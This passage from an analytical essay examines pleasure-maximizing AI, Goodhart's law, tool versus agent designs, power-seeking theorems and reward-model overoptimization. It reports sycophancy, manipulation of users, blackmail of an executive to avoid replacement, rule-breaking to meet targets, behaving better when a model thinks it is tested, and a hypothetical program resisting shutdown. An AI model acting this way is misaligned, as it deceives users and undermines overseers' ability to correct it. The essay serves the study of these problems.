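The argument works for beliefs but is much weaker for goals. The programmers' protest is evidence about what they wanted, but it affects the machine's decision only if the machine's goal refers to what they wanted. A machine that maximizes activity in hedonic hotspots can recognize that its neuroscience may be wrong and still correctly conclude that the drip would increase that activity. Bostrom made the same point about a machine that understands that its programmers meant something else.

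Loosemore's better suggestion is code that compares the machine's plans with its programmers' stated intentions. As Loosemore recounts, Yudkowsky had called such checking an extremely good idea but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this odd, because a machine that has to ask before it acts would have to ask the programmers before operating on them. A goal of getting as much approval as possible directly rewards tampering with the people who give it, while a requirement to ask first does not. Muehlhauser and Helm would reply that a superoptimizer treats any rule outside its goals as an obstacle to get around.

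Loosemore also thinks these scenarios assume an old-fashioned design in which a logical engine pursues explicitly written goals. Human brains instead seem to balance many weak constraints at once, so a single mistaken statement can't control them so easily. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) makes a related argument about large language models. They learn from human writing, so they absorb people's values along with their knowledge, and Heylighen concludes that the supposed separation between intelligence and values does not apply to them.

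Language models weaken one part of Yudkowsky's case. A machine no longer has to learn what a smile is from a small set of photographs, and a current model can readily explain why a molecular smiley is not a happy person. But Heylighen also accepts that reward hacking, in which a system finds loopholes in the function used to score it, is a real problem. A model may understand happiness very well while its training rewards something else, such as answers that make people look happy.

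Heylighen adds that no physical computer could work out a complete scoring function for the real world, because there are too many combinations to consider. This would rule out a perfect pleasure-maximizer, but not a crude one powerful enough to do great harm.

### What does our revulsion prove?

Muehlhauser and Helm also treat our dislike of a pleasure-filled universe as evidence against hedonism. This argument is separate from the claim that the genie is the problem, which has little bearing on whether hedonism is true. If our dislike does refute hedonism, it would do so even if nobody could ever build the genie.

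There is little evidence for this reaction. When Muehlhauser posted *Draft of Muehlhauser & Helm, ‘The Singularity and Machine Ethics’* online, one reader asked for a citation to someone who thinks that "orgasmium" (another name for hedonium) is less than ideal, or that most people think so. The finished chapter cites nobody at that point. Most readers probably do recoil, but they may be reacting partly to the fact that the machine in these stories also kills people or operates on them without permission. To find out what people think of the pleasure itself, one would have to ask them about a machine that used only lifeless matter and left everyone alone.

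The psychology research that Muehlhauser and Helm cite makes the inference even harder to defend. They describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and researchers then secretly handed some of them the other photograph. Few noticed, and the rest explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. The chapter also reports that the smell of fresh bread can affect moral judgments. If people understand their own values this poorly, their disgust at an imaginary universe is weak evidence about what they value, and even weaker evidence about what is good, since people can value things that aren't good. Muehlhauser and Helm do call their scenarios "intuition pumps" and offer the psychology as possibly stronger evidence, but it supports the claim that human values are complex and hard to specify, which a hedonist can accept without giving up hedonism.

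The philosopher John Danaher, writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), found a related ambiguity when he rewrote the chapter's reasoning as a formal argument. The first premise is that we are probably doomed if something vastly more powerful than us has values that undermine ours. The second is that any superintelligent machine we build will probably have both that power and such values. The conclusion is that such a machine would probably bring doom.

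Danaher asked whose values "our own" refers to. It can't mean everyone's, because people's values conflict and some are violent. He therefore suggested talking about the best available moral values. He read Muehlhauser and Helm as casting doubt on the optimist's claim that a machine with those values would not be a threat.

The change of wording matters a great deal for hedonism. Hedonium is a disaster for anyone who does not want to become part of it if the standard is what people actually want, but it may not be a failure if the standard is the correct morality. In Bostrom's case, hedonistic utilitarianism is true, so better moral philosophy would not necessarily save us.

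Danaher considered the premise about power controversial too. Some researchers think it may be possible to build a superintelligent machine that only answers questions, or to confine one so that it cannot act on the world. A pleasure-maximizer like that would be a far more capable version of JEREMY, and people would still decide whether to take its advice.

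## What changes when an adviser becomes an agent?

We can examine how much depends on leaving the decision to people by imagining that JEREMY's scoring rule stays the same while the rest of the program changes in stages. First, the program draws up its own list of actions. It then estimates people's pleasure for itself, plans years ahead, carries out the plan with the highest total, and finally protects its ability to keep running. At every stage, each person still adds or subtracts at most 1.6.

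### Drawing up the list of options

JEREMY evaluates only the actions its user enters. Someone choosing between two ways to spend an evening leaves out almost everything else they could do, including harmful acts such as robbing the neighbors. A program that searches for its own options loses this protection, which its designers may not have noticed they were relying on.

If an evening involves ten people, no option can score more than 16. The easiest way to beat that score is to involve more people, and if the program can propose creating new minds, there is no obvious limit to how many it can add. Ten billion new minds that would very likely have very pleasurable lives add 16 billion to the total. Making all of the roughly eight billion people alive today as miserable as the scale allows subtracts only 12.8 billion. A plan that did both would therefore score 3.2 billion, while one that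 left everyone feeling neutral would score zero. If everyone alive would otherwise very likely have a somewhat pleasurable life, worth 0.8 each, the plan would need slightly more than 12 billion new minds to score higher than leaving people as they are.

A utilitarian who thinks only existing people count would leave the new minds out of the sum. JEREMY's users did this without thinking, because they typed in the names of people they knew.

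Shulman and colleagues borrow Gary Drescher's distinction between situation-action machines and choice machines, which fits this first change well. A situation-action machine follows rules specifying a response to each kind of stimulus, so its goals are only implicit in those rules. It can behave in sophisticated ways, but it handles new situations badly. A choice machine assigns a value to every outcome and picks the action with the highest expected value, so it can find a suitable action in circumstances its designers never imagined. JEREMY's formula belongs in a choice machine, but JEREMY's users applied it only to situations they already understood. Once the program does the searching itself, the formula also applies to situations nobody has considered.

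As long as a person still rates the options and makes the decision, the ten billion minds are only a silly suggestion. A more likely harm comes from a plan that looks sensible but hurts someone the user forgot to list. A search through thousands of plans will tend to rank such plans near the top, because an overlooked harm makes a plan score better than it should.

### Estimating people's pleasure

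Nobody can rate thousands of options by hand, so the next version of the program predicts pleasure from something it can observe, such as faces, purchases or the ratings people give its advice. These observations may not match pleasure, a specification gap that JEREMY left to its user. Relying on them can also make the program's advice harmful, even though the program still cannot act. If it learns from how much people like its answers, it can raise its score by choosing pleasing ones. For example, telling Ann that a quarrel was entirely Bob's fault may please her more than the truth would.

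Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Users noticed that it flattered them and praised bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that the model had also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The update had done well in automated tests and in a trial with users, and OpenAI released it even though some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off.

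In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced worse behavior by training language models to get good ratings from simulated users, in settings that included therapy conversations and help with bookings. The models learned to manipulate and deceive the users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, a model could learn to recognize and manipulate them while treating everyone else properly, so anyone checking a random sample of its conversations would probably have seen nothing wrong.

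*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) reports that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than other people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, flattering answers made people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to resolve it. Participants still rated those answers as better and trusted the model more.

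A hedonist could object that these results don't count against pleasure as an objective, since a thumbs-up records only a moment's satisfaction and a ruined friendship takes away far more pleasure than that. This is a fair defense of hedonism as a theory of value, but the results still show that an adviser can cause harm without any power to act, if it learns from people's reactions and enough people listen to it. The GPT-4o episode was short because people outside the system noticed the problem and could switch back to the old version.

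### Planning years ahead

JEREMY compares single actions. A program that plans over years can accept losses now for later gains, as people do when they train for a career. If it scores each year separately, two very pleasurable years will outweigh a year of misery, whether or not the people affected would agree to the trade.

Long plans also expose a weakness in JEREMY's likelihoods. The lowest it can assign is 0.2, for an outcome that is "not very likely". This does little damage when friends are comparing restaurants, but a scheme with a one-in-a-million chance of creating the ten billion blissful minds would also get 0.2, and so would score 4 billion. With the true probability, it would score 20,000. A designer could easily fix this by allowing smaller likelihoods.

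More generally, the program now has reasons to pursue things that are not pleasant in themselves. In *The basic AI drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that systems with harmless goals may still behave harmfully unless their designers take care to prevent it. He predicted that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would show certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something counteracts them. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. More computing power would help it, and so would money for chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

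Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called this idea the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things help achieve a very wide range of final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological urge. Most people file tax returns for practical reasons, for example, and we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do so.

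Bostrom lists five of these widely useful aims: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. All five would help a pleasure-maximizer. It could create more pleasure later if it still existed and still cared about pleasure. Greater intelligence and better technology would help it produce more pleasure from the same materials, and more materials would let it build more minds. None of these aims depends on hedonism in particular. A machine calculating the digits of pi would have similar reasons to seek most of them.

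A modest goal does not necessarily remove these reasons. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32 and that each one meets the specification, and then check again. Each check would add less certainty than the one before, but the agent would continue unless another action would serve its goal better. JEREMY's crude scale happens to prevent this, because it scores every "very likely" outcome at 0.8, so the program gains nothing from making a very likely success more certain. Replacing the three likelihoods with exact probabilities, to stop the program from choosing long shots, would bring back the reason to keep checking.

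Bostrom adds several qualifications. An agent with access to reliable experts may not need to become more intelligent. If it can't easily gather resources or turn them into something useful, expansion may not be worth the effort. Powerful rivals are a further complication. Even if we know that an agent has these reasons, we can't infer how it will act on them, because a superintelligence might think of methods that people would not.

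### Carrying out the choice

So far the program has only displayed its plans. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the case for stopping there in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the organization where much of the early work on dangerous superintelligence took place. He argued that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then summarizes the calculation for its user, while an agent carries out the action.

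Karnofsky's example of a tool is Google Maps. It scores possible routes by distance and traffic and displays the best one, and a driver who dislikes it can ask for another. The program isn't trying to get the driver to take that route, so it has no reason to trick them. Karnofsky thought that a tool with general intelligence could work the same way and that people could use it to study the safety of agents before building any, and JEREMY fits his description of such a tool.

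Karnofsky also answered some objections. If a tool needs more data to score its options, it can output a description of the data and the reason for collecting it, and people can decide whether to allow it. If it can improve its own design, its owners can stop the process after a fixed number of steps and get a better tool. Someone might build an agent anyway to get ahead of competitors, but he thought such a person would be unlikely to slow down for a theory of safe agents either.

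The sycophantic chatbots complicate Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to mislead. In his description, Google Maps scores the routes and then reports the scores. OpenAI and Williams and colleagues used ratings to train the replies themselves, so each reply became something like an action aimed at the user. A chatbot that only produces text may therefore still not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. To keep a hedonic adviser a tool, its designers would have to score the options by the pleasure they would bring, without rewarding the program for how its report makes the reader feel.

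Many readers doubted the distinction would last. In the comments on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, which reposted the argument for discussion, several pointed out that anyone with a powerful tool could easily turn it into an agent, and would have reason to, because agents would be faster. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* develops this reply with one argument about economics and another about intelligence.

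The economic argument for agents is that people slow machines down. If human supervision takes up half the time of each trading decision, speeding up the program can at most double the overall speed unless the supervisor is removed. Supervisors may eventually stop improving the decisions too. In "advanced chess", where people and chess programs play as teams, strong human players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch mistakes. As the programs improved, the people contributed less, and from around 2007 games were increasingly decided by human errors that the opposing program could exploit.

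Branwen observes that an agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can choose only to report. It can also decide which data to collect, which experiment to run and how long to think about a problem, and making these decisions helps it learn. A tool that leaves all these choices to people will often be less capable.

Branwen also doubts that human approval offers much protection. People check a system less as they come to trust it, and a summary can leave out the drawback that would have mattered most to them. Even advice from Google Maps changes the traffic, because so many drivers follow it. A hedonic adviser with hundreds of millions of users could likewise shape how a whole society lives, even if no single user had handed over control.

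The history of language models since then supports Branwen's forecast. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a language model is not much of an agent on its own, but people can place it inside a larger program that gives it a goal, has it write a plan, carries out the plan and reports the results to it. Companies now offer the same models both as chatbots and as agents. Karnofsky was right that the two steps are separable, but joining them takes little work.

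Letting the program act on its own advice makes every earlier fault more dangerous. When it only gave advice, an absurd option, a mistaken estimate or a reckless gamble did no damage unless a person acted on it. Now the program can act on it thousands of times before anyone notices, and some of the results may be irreversible.

### The assumptions behind a safe moral machine

Shulman and colleagues identified four assumptions in machine ethics and paired each with a design problem that arises when the assumption fails.

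If the machine can alter its own design, it needs goals that it won't rewrite. A program that scored plans by the pleasure they produced would be unlikely to replace that goal, because it would predict less pleasure from doing so. This makes its behavior steadier, but it also makes a mistake in the goal harder to correct.

As long as people are more powerful than the machine, they can give it reasons to cooperate. A pleasure-maximizer that depends on its owners for electricity and repairs has to keep them on its side, whatever it plans to do later. Once it can manage without them, only its own goals will restrain it. Shulman and colleagues therefore concluded that a very powerful machine must want the outcomes humanity wants, and want them for their own sake.

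Tests become less informative as the program's abilities and surroundings change. A hundred tests with Ann and Bob don't show what it will do when it first becomes able to create minds. Its best-scoring action could change from holding a dinner party to causing a catastrophe, even if its scoring rule stayed the same.

Gradual, supervised development could also end abruptly. Shulman and colleagues thought that machines designing better machines might cause a sudden jump in ability, leaving a superintelligence free to pursue whatever goals it had at that moment. This is the most speculative of the four problems, and the others could arise without it. For example, a company can give an agent too much freedom after years of gradual progress.

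They recommended building something close to a choice machine, with values that fully reflect those of humanity, because they reasoned that rules tied to familiar situations would fail in unfamiliar ones. But the plan for ten billion minds was also found by a choice machine, so this remedy works only if the values are right. Limiting the machine's options would depend less on the values, but it would also make the machine much less useful.

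### Would it let people switch it off?

The last change, in which the program protects its ability to continue, does not require a separate instruction. Suppose the program expects to create its ten billion minds if it keeps running, for a score of 16 billion. If its operators switch it off, it expects the eight billion people alive today to have somewhat pleasurable lives, for a score of 6.4 billion. It will then prefer to keep running, and will resist the operators if doing so takes few enough resources. It can do this without fearing death or valuing its own existence. If the operators planned to replace it with a better pleasure-maximizer, it would have a reason to help them.

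In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to prove a much more general result about agents whose goals we do not know. They describe the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that lead from one to another. A reward function gives each state a number. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward over time. The agent may discount future rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay.

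They define power as the ability to achieve many different goals. The power of a state *s* is

POWER(*s*, γ) = [(1 − γ)/γ] × E[V*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

where V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and R(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, which the agent can no longer affect. E stands for the average over many possible reward functions, and the first factor puts the result on a convenient scale.

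Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has been switched off stays in one state forever, so its power is ½, the average of one random number. If it can choose between two states and stay in the one with the higher reward, its power is ⅔, the average of the larger of two random numbers. With nine states to choose from, its power is 0.9. More options give the agent a better chance of reaching a high reward, whichever states turn out to have one.

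Turner and colleagues show that, when the environment has certain symmetries, actions that keep more options open are optimal for most reward functions. "Most" here means that if the rewards in any reward function are rearranged among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting functions favor the actions that keep more options open as favor the alternatives. For example, suppose an agent can settle permanently in any of four states, one of which is being off, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards to the four states, and being off is best in only six of them.

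These theorems cover only optimal policies in a finite world that the agent can fully observe, and real systems are seldom optimal. They also give equal weight to every arrangement of the rewards, although designers try to choose good ones. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits. They only conjecture that agents which care about the distant future will tend to gather resources at the expense of others, and they had no formal account of when seeking power in their sense would take power away from anyone else.

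Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this leaves a large gap. Money would help a person achieve many goals, but that person may still refuse to rob a bank because they also care about other people, fairness and the law. Similarly, power may be useful to an agent that would never pursue it if doing so would terribly harm others. Supporting predictions of catastrophe would require showing that many agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

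Thorstad also objects to how the theorems count states. Suppose designers replace the off state with "Dreamland", a large group of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move among but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorems imply that going there is best under most reward functions. In the four-state example, replacing the off state with 97 dream states would make one of them best in 97% of the arrangements. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then they would have an easy way to make agents harmless. If they reply that a sensible agent would see all the dream states as much the same, they can no longer rely on counting states alone.

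We also learn little about which goals an agent is likely to have by counting the possible ones. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A person with those two values swapped could exist, but Thorstad could not easily have become that person. Training may likewise make some goals far more likely than others.

These are strong objections to predicting what an unknown agent will do, but they have much less force against predictions about a pleasure-maximizer, because its objective is known and nobody has to count the alternatives. It would not choose Dreamland, since counting sheep creates no pleasure. It also has no separate concern for fairness or law to restrain it, and it counts harm to people only as displeasure, which enough new pleasure can outweigh. Thorstad uses the term "rapid swamping" for an agent that values some goal so highly that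 achieving it could outweigh the disempowerment of humanity. The comparison of 16 billion with 12.8 billion is an example.

Thorstad could correctly reply that nobody has shown that people will build such an agent. The example of the ten billion minds also gives the program abilities that no machine has. A household robot with the same objective might be unable to stop its owner from unplugging it, and might produce more pleasure by making tea. The objective gives the program a reason to resist only when resisting is possible and is expected to produce more pleasure.

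Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion about agents in general. Using decision trees instead of Turner and colleagues' model, Tarsney finds an element of truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But in many situations we cannot rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals, because different options give it more control over different things. The claim is more useful for predicting an agent's behavior when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, since that would help with almost any goal.

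### Do models act on their own advice?

Part of Thorstad's case against catastrophe is that language models understand morality well. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumors to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused and said that its purpose would be to save lives and reduce suffering. This is good evidence that the model would not give such advice, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it were running the research.

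Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues (2025) examined conduct more directly in *Agentic Misalignment* by giving 16 models from several companies control of email accounts in simulated firms. In one scenario, a model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of trials. Some models wrote in their reasoning that blackmail was unethical and then did it anyway. Instructing models not to blackmail people made blackmail less common but did not eliminate it.

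The researchers designed the scenario to leave the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so 96% is not an estimate of how often models would resort to blackmail in an ordinary office. The models may also have treated the scenario as fiction. In another version of the experiment, however, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the trials in which it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was being tested. This suggests that tests can make a model look better behaved than it would be in practice.

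*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li and colleagues, 2025) provides a closer comparison. It tested 12 models as agents in 40 multi-step scenarios that measured success by a business target. In one version of each scenario, the instructions demanded the result. The other version only put pressure on the agent to reach the target, which helped to separate obedience from misconduct that the agent came up with itself. Violation rates ranged from 1.3% to 71.4%, and nine of the models fell between 30% and 50%. When separately asked to judge the agents' actions, the models often recognized their own conduct as unethical.

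These agents pursued business targets, not pleasure, and newer models may behave differently. But when a model condemned its own actions, ignorance of ethics cannot explain its misconduct. Models also varied widely, which suggests that becoming an agent does not make misconduct inevitable. A company that vetted one of the worse models only by asking for its moral opinions could have approved an agent that would break the rules to meet its target.

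## How does stronger optimization spoil a measure of pleasure?

The plan for ten billion blissful minds scored highest under JEREMY's rule as soon as a program could find it. A stronger search does not always end this badly. The result depends on how well the measure tracks what we care about in the rare outcomes that only a strong search reaches.

### Measuring the strength of a search

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed measuring a system's strength by the fraction of all possible outcomes that serve its goal at least as well as the one it achieved. This fraction is the chance that an outcome picked at random would do at least as well. Yudkowsky expressed it in bits, the number of times one would have to halve the full set of outcomes to reduce it to that fraction. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of a system that achieves the second best of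 eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, and halving eight twice leaves two, so the measure is two bits.

Choosing the best of *n* equally likely options takes log₂ *n* bits of optimization. JEREMY applies at most 1.6 bits when a user enters three actions, while a program that finds the best of a million plans applies about 20.

Bits measure how rare an outcome is, not how much depends on it, so choosing the best of a million nearly identical dinner menus also takes 20 bits. One reader complained that the measure leaves out how many attempts a system needed and mostly reflects the size of the problem. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody could calculate the measure exactly for most real problems.

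Researchers who train language models usually use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which also works for systems that choose partly at random. It compares how often a model gives each response after optimization with how often it gave that response before. If nothing has changed, the divergence is zero. It is large if the model now often gives responses that it would hardly ever have given before. Let *q*₀(*x*) be the original probability of response *x*, and *q*(*x*) the new one. Then

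D(*q* ‖ *q*₀) = Σₓ *q*(*x*) log [*q*(*x*) / *q*₀(*x*)]

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats, each about 1.44 bits. If a model was once equally likely to give any of *n* responses and now always gives the same one, the divergence is log *n*, which agrees with Yudkowsky's measure.

The simplest way to optimize a language model's output is best-of-*n* sampling. The model writes *n* responses, a scoring program rates them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. The divergence is then

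log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

This is less than log *n* because the winner varies from one batch to the next. Each response has a percentile *u* between 0 and 1, based on its score. The winner of *n* draws has percentile *u* with density *n*·*u*ⁿ⁻¹, and the average logarithm of that density is the formula above. It gives 0.43 nats for three draws and 10 nats for 60,000. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true divergence can be lower. If a model has only four equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed log 4, or 1.4 nats, for any *n*.

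### Four ways for a measure to fail

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down when people use them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

The most basic variant is regressional. Suppose a machine looks through a thousand past evenings for the one that guests rated highest. It was probably a very good evening, but the guests were probably also in a generous mood or misread the scale. With any inexact measure, selecting for a high score selects partly for error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this variant as the easiest to deal with, because one can discount high scores in advance.

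In extremal Goodhart, selection leads to outcomes unlike those in which people observed the relationship between the measure and pleasure. People who smile more on an ordinary day may well be enjoying themselves more, but nobody has observed a person who smiles ten thousand times a day. The relationship may always have been a curve that looked straight over the usual range, or it may change abruptly at some point. A brain scanner calibrated on people eating chocolate could give meaningless readings for someone on a huge dose of a drug. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because the change can be sudden.

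Causal Goodhart occurs when a machine interferes with whatever connects the measure to the goal. Pleasure moves the facial muscles, which produce a smile. A machine that measures pleasure by counting smiles could paralyze people's faces into grins, raising the count without adding any pleasure. It could also change the recorded count directly. Some interference is harmless. Good health brings both pleasure and sound sleep, so a machine might use sleep to measure pleasure. If it made everyone healthy, people would enjoy life more, but the remaining differences in sleep would be a poorer guide to who was happy.

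In adversarial Goodhart, someone with different goals exploits the measure. If a machine helps the least happy people first, people have a reason to exaggerate their misery. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, in which the British offered a reward for dead cobras and people began breeding them. When developers train a model on users' ratings, the model itself can exploit the measure. The language models that learned to manipulate their simulated users did something like this.

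A single disaster can involve several of these mechanisms. The molecular smiley faces are an extremal failure, because they look nothing like the training examples, and also a causal one, because the machine produces the sign of happiness directly.

### Two curves that start out alike

Let P be the measured pleasure in an outcome and V its true value. For a hedonist, V is the actual pleasure in the outcome. For everyone else, V includes other things, so even a perfect measure of pleasure could be a poor guide to it. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so if V falls as optimization for P gets stronger, we can't tell from that fall alone whether the measure or the theory of value is at fault.

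First suppose that V and P are jointly normal, as they are when P is V plus an independent error and both follow bell curves. If V and the error each have an average of zero, the expected value of an outcome with measured pleasure P is

E[V | P] = P × Var(V) / [Var(V) + Var(error)]

where Var stands for variance, a measure of spread. If V and the error have equal variances, half of any measured improvement is real. Taking the standard deviation of V as the unit, the best of three outcomes has an average P of about 1.2 and an average V of 0.6. With a thousand outcomes the averages are 4.6 and 2.3, and with a million they are 6.9 and 3.4. Anyone who takes the measure at face value will be more and more disappointed, but the outcomes keep getting better. In this case, a stronger optimizer is simply a better one.

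Now suppose instead that

V = P − 0.2P²

At first V rises almost as fast as P. It peaks at 1.25 when P is 2.5, falls back to zero when P is 5, and is −4.8 when P is 8. For example, P might measure how pleased people look with a machine's advice. A little encouragement does them good, but praise for everything they do eventually ruins their judgment.

To connect this curve with optimization strength, we need to know how rare the high scores are. Suppose each additional unit of P is about 2.7 times harder to find, so that an optimizer which finds a one-in-*n* outcome reaches P = log *n*:

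| Outcome found | Strength in bits | P | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 3 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| One in 12 | 3.6 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| One in 148 | 7.2 | 5.0 | 0.0 |
| One in 3,000 | 11.6 | 8.0 | −4.8 |
| One in a million | 19.9 | 13.8 | −24.4 |

These numbers are invented, but they show how an objective could work well in JEREMY and fail badly in a stronger machine. A developer who increased the search from three options to twelve would see real improvement and might reasonably conclude that searching more is better.

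Data on ordinary outcomes might not reveal the problem. If researchers studied outcomes spread evenly between P = 0 and P = 2, they would find a correlation of almost 0.99 between P and V. A straight line fitted to their data would predict V = 4.9 at P = 8, but the true value is −4.8.

Stronger optimization therefore does harm only when the measure and the value diverge at extremes that the optimizer can reach. They never diverge enough to make the outcome worse in the jointly normal case, but they do in the second case, where increasing the strength helps at first and then does harm.

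### Rare but enormous errors

Even when the error is independent of the true value, its distribution matters. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) distinguish light-tailed errors from heavy-tailed ones. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of increasingly extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Wealth is heavy-tailed, with a few people holding many thousands of times the average, while adult height is light-tailed, with nobody ten times as tall as average.

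Suppose a pleasure sensor is usually accurate but sometimes malfunctions and inflates the score. Even small malfunctions are rare, and each doubling in size makes them four times rarer. The highest-scoring of three outcomes will probably be a pleasant one with an accurate score. The highest-scoring of a trillion will almost certainly be the one with the biggest malfunction, and there is no reason to expect it to be more pleasant than average. Kwa and colleagues prove that as the required score rises without limit, the expected true value of the outcomes that reach it returns to the average for all outcomes. If the error is independent and has sufficiently light tails, and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value instead grows without limit.

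El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call over-optimization weak Goodhart when it is useless and strong Goodhart when it is harmful. The malfunctioning sensor is an example of weak Goodhart. The machine wastes effort and may miss better outcomes, but the expected result is no worse than that of a random choice.

When scores have heavy tails, the average score can also change a lot while the KL divergence stays small. Suppose a machine behaves exactly as before except once in a million times, when it picks an outcome in which the sensor adds ten million points. Its average score rises by ten points. If that outcome previously had a probability of one in a hundred trillion, the divergence is only about 0.00002 nats. Keeping a machine statistically close to its old behavior therefore doesn't guarantee that its high scores are real.

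Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models, programs that score a language model's responses by predicting how much people would like them. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of random or model-written texts and searched for texts with unusually high scores. The results were mostly consistent with light tails. The search was far from exhaustive, and neither reward model measured pleasure.

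A measure of total pleasure would probably behave worse, because if a machine is wrong about whether some kind of tiny mind can feel anything, the error grows with every copy it makes. Capping the total score would help, but it causes another problem. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading machine that has no reason to avoid huge losses once its designers cap its score.

Even light-tailed errors can spoil the measure if they depend on the true value. Suppose the true value V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the measure is exact except for mediocre outcomes, those with V between −1 and 1, where the error has a standard deviation of 2. Only about one outcome in a billion has a true value of 6 or more, but an outcome with a true value just below 1 has more than a 0.5% chance of scoring that high. A strong search will therefore select almost entirely mediocre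 outcomes that the measure overrates. Kwa and colleagues think some kind of dependence between error and true value explains why real reward models lead to worse results under strong optimization, even though their scores look light-tailed.

### Overoptimization in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, published the first scaling laws for this effect, formulas that relate it to the amount of optimization and the size of the models. They needed far more judgments than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, as the judge. They called it the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth.

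Gao and colleagues used the gold model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses to ordinary requests. They used 90,000 of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-*n* sampling or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold model's scores along the way.

The proxy scores kept rising, while the gold scores rose and then fell. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and R the gain in the average gold score. The results fitted two formulas:

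Best-of-*n*: R = *d*(α − β*d*)

Reinforcement learning: R = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The gold score improves more from a given amount of optimization when α is larger, and it declines earlier and more steeply when β is larger. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the first formula gives the same curve as V = P − 0.2P², with *d* in place of P. The gold score would then peak at a divergence of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples to reach.

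Gao and colleagues attributed part of the gap between proxy and gold scores to regressional Goodhart, and most of the decline to extremal Goodhart. In their example, longer answers are always better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra words add nothing.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. They could make this forecast because they had the gold scores to fit the curve to. Developers who lack a trustworthy measure of what they want cannot fit such a curve, and Maier, Maier and David (2025) warn in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that developers cannot know in advance where more optimization will start to do harm. Maier and colleagues also argue that the harmful form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default under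 strong optimization, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) supports this claim with a theorem about sufficiently capable agents.

Larger proxies led to higher peaks and slower declines, and more training data generally helped too. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

The larger language model did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller one. The model with 6 billion parameters gave better responses from the start and gained less from optimization than the one with 1.2 billion, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence. However, Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they thought both models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might fail for models that could.

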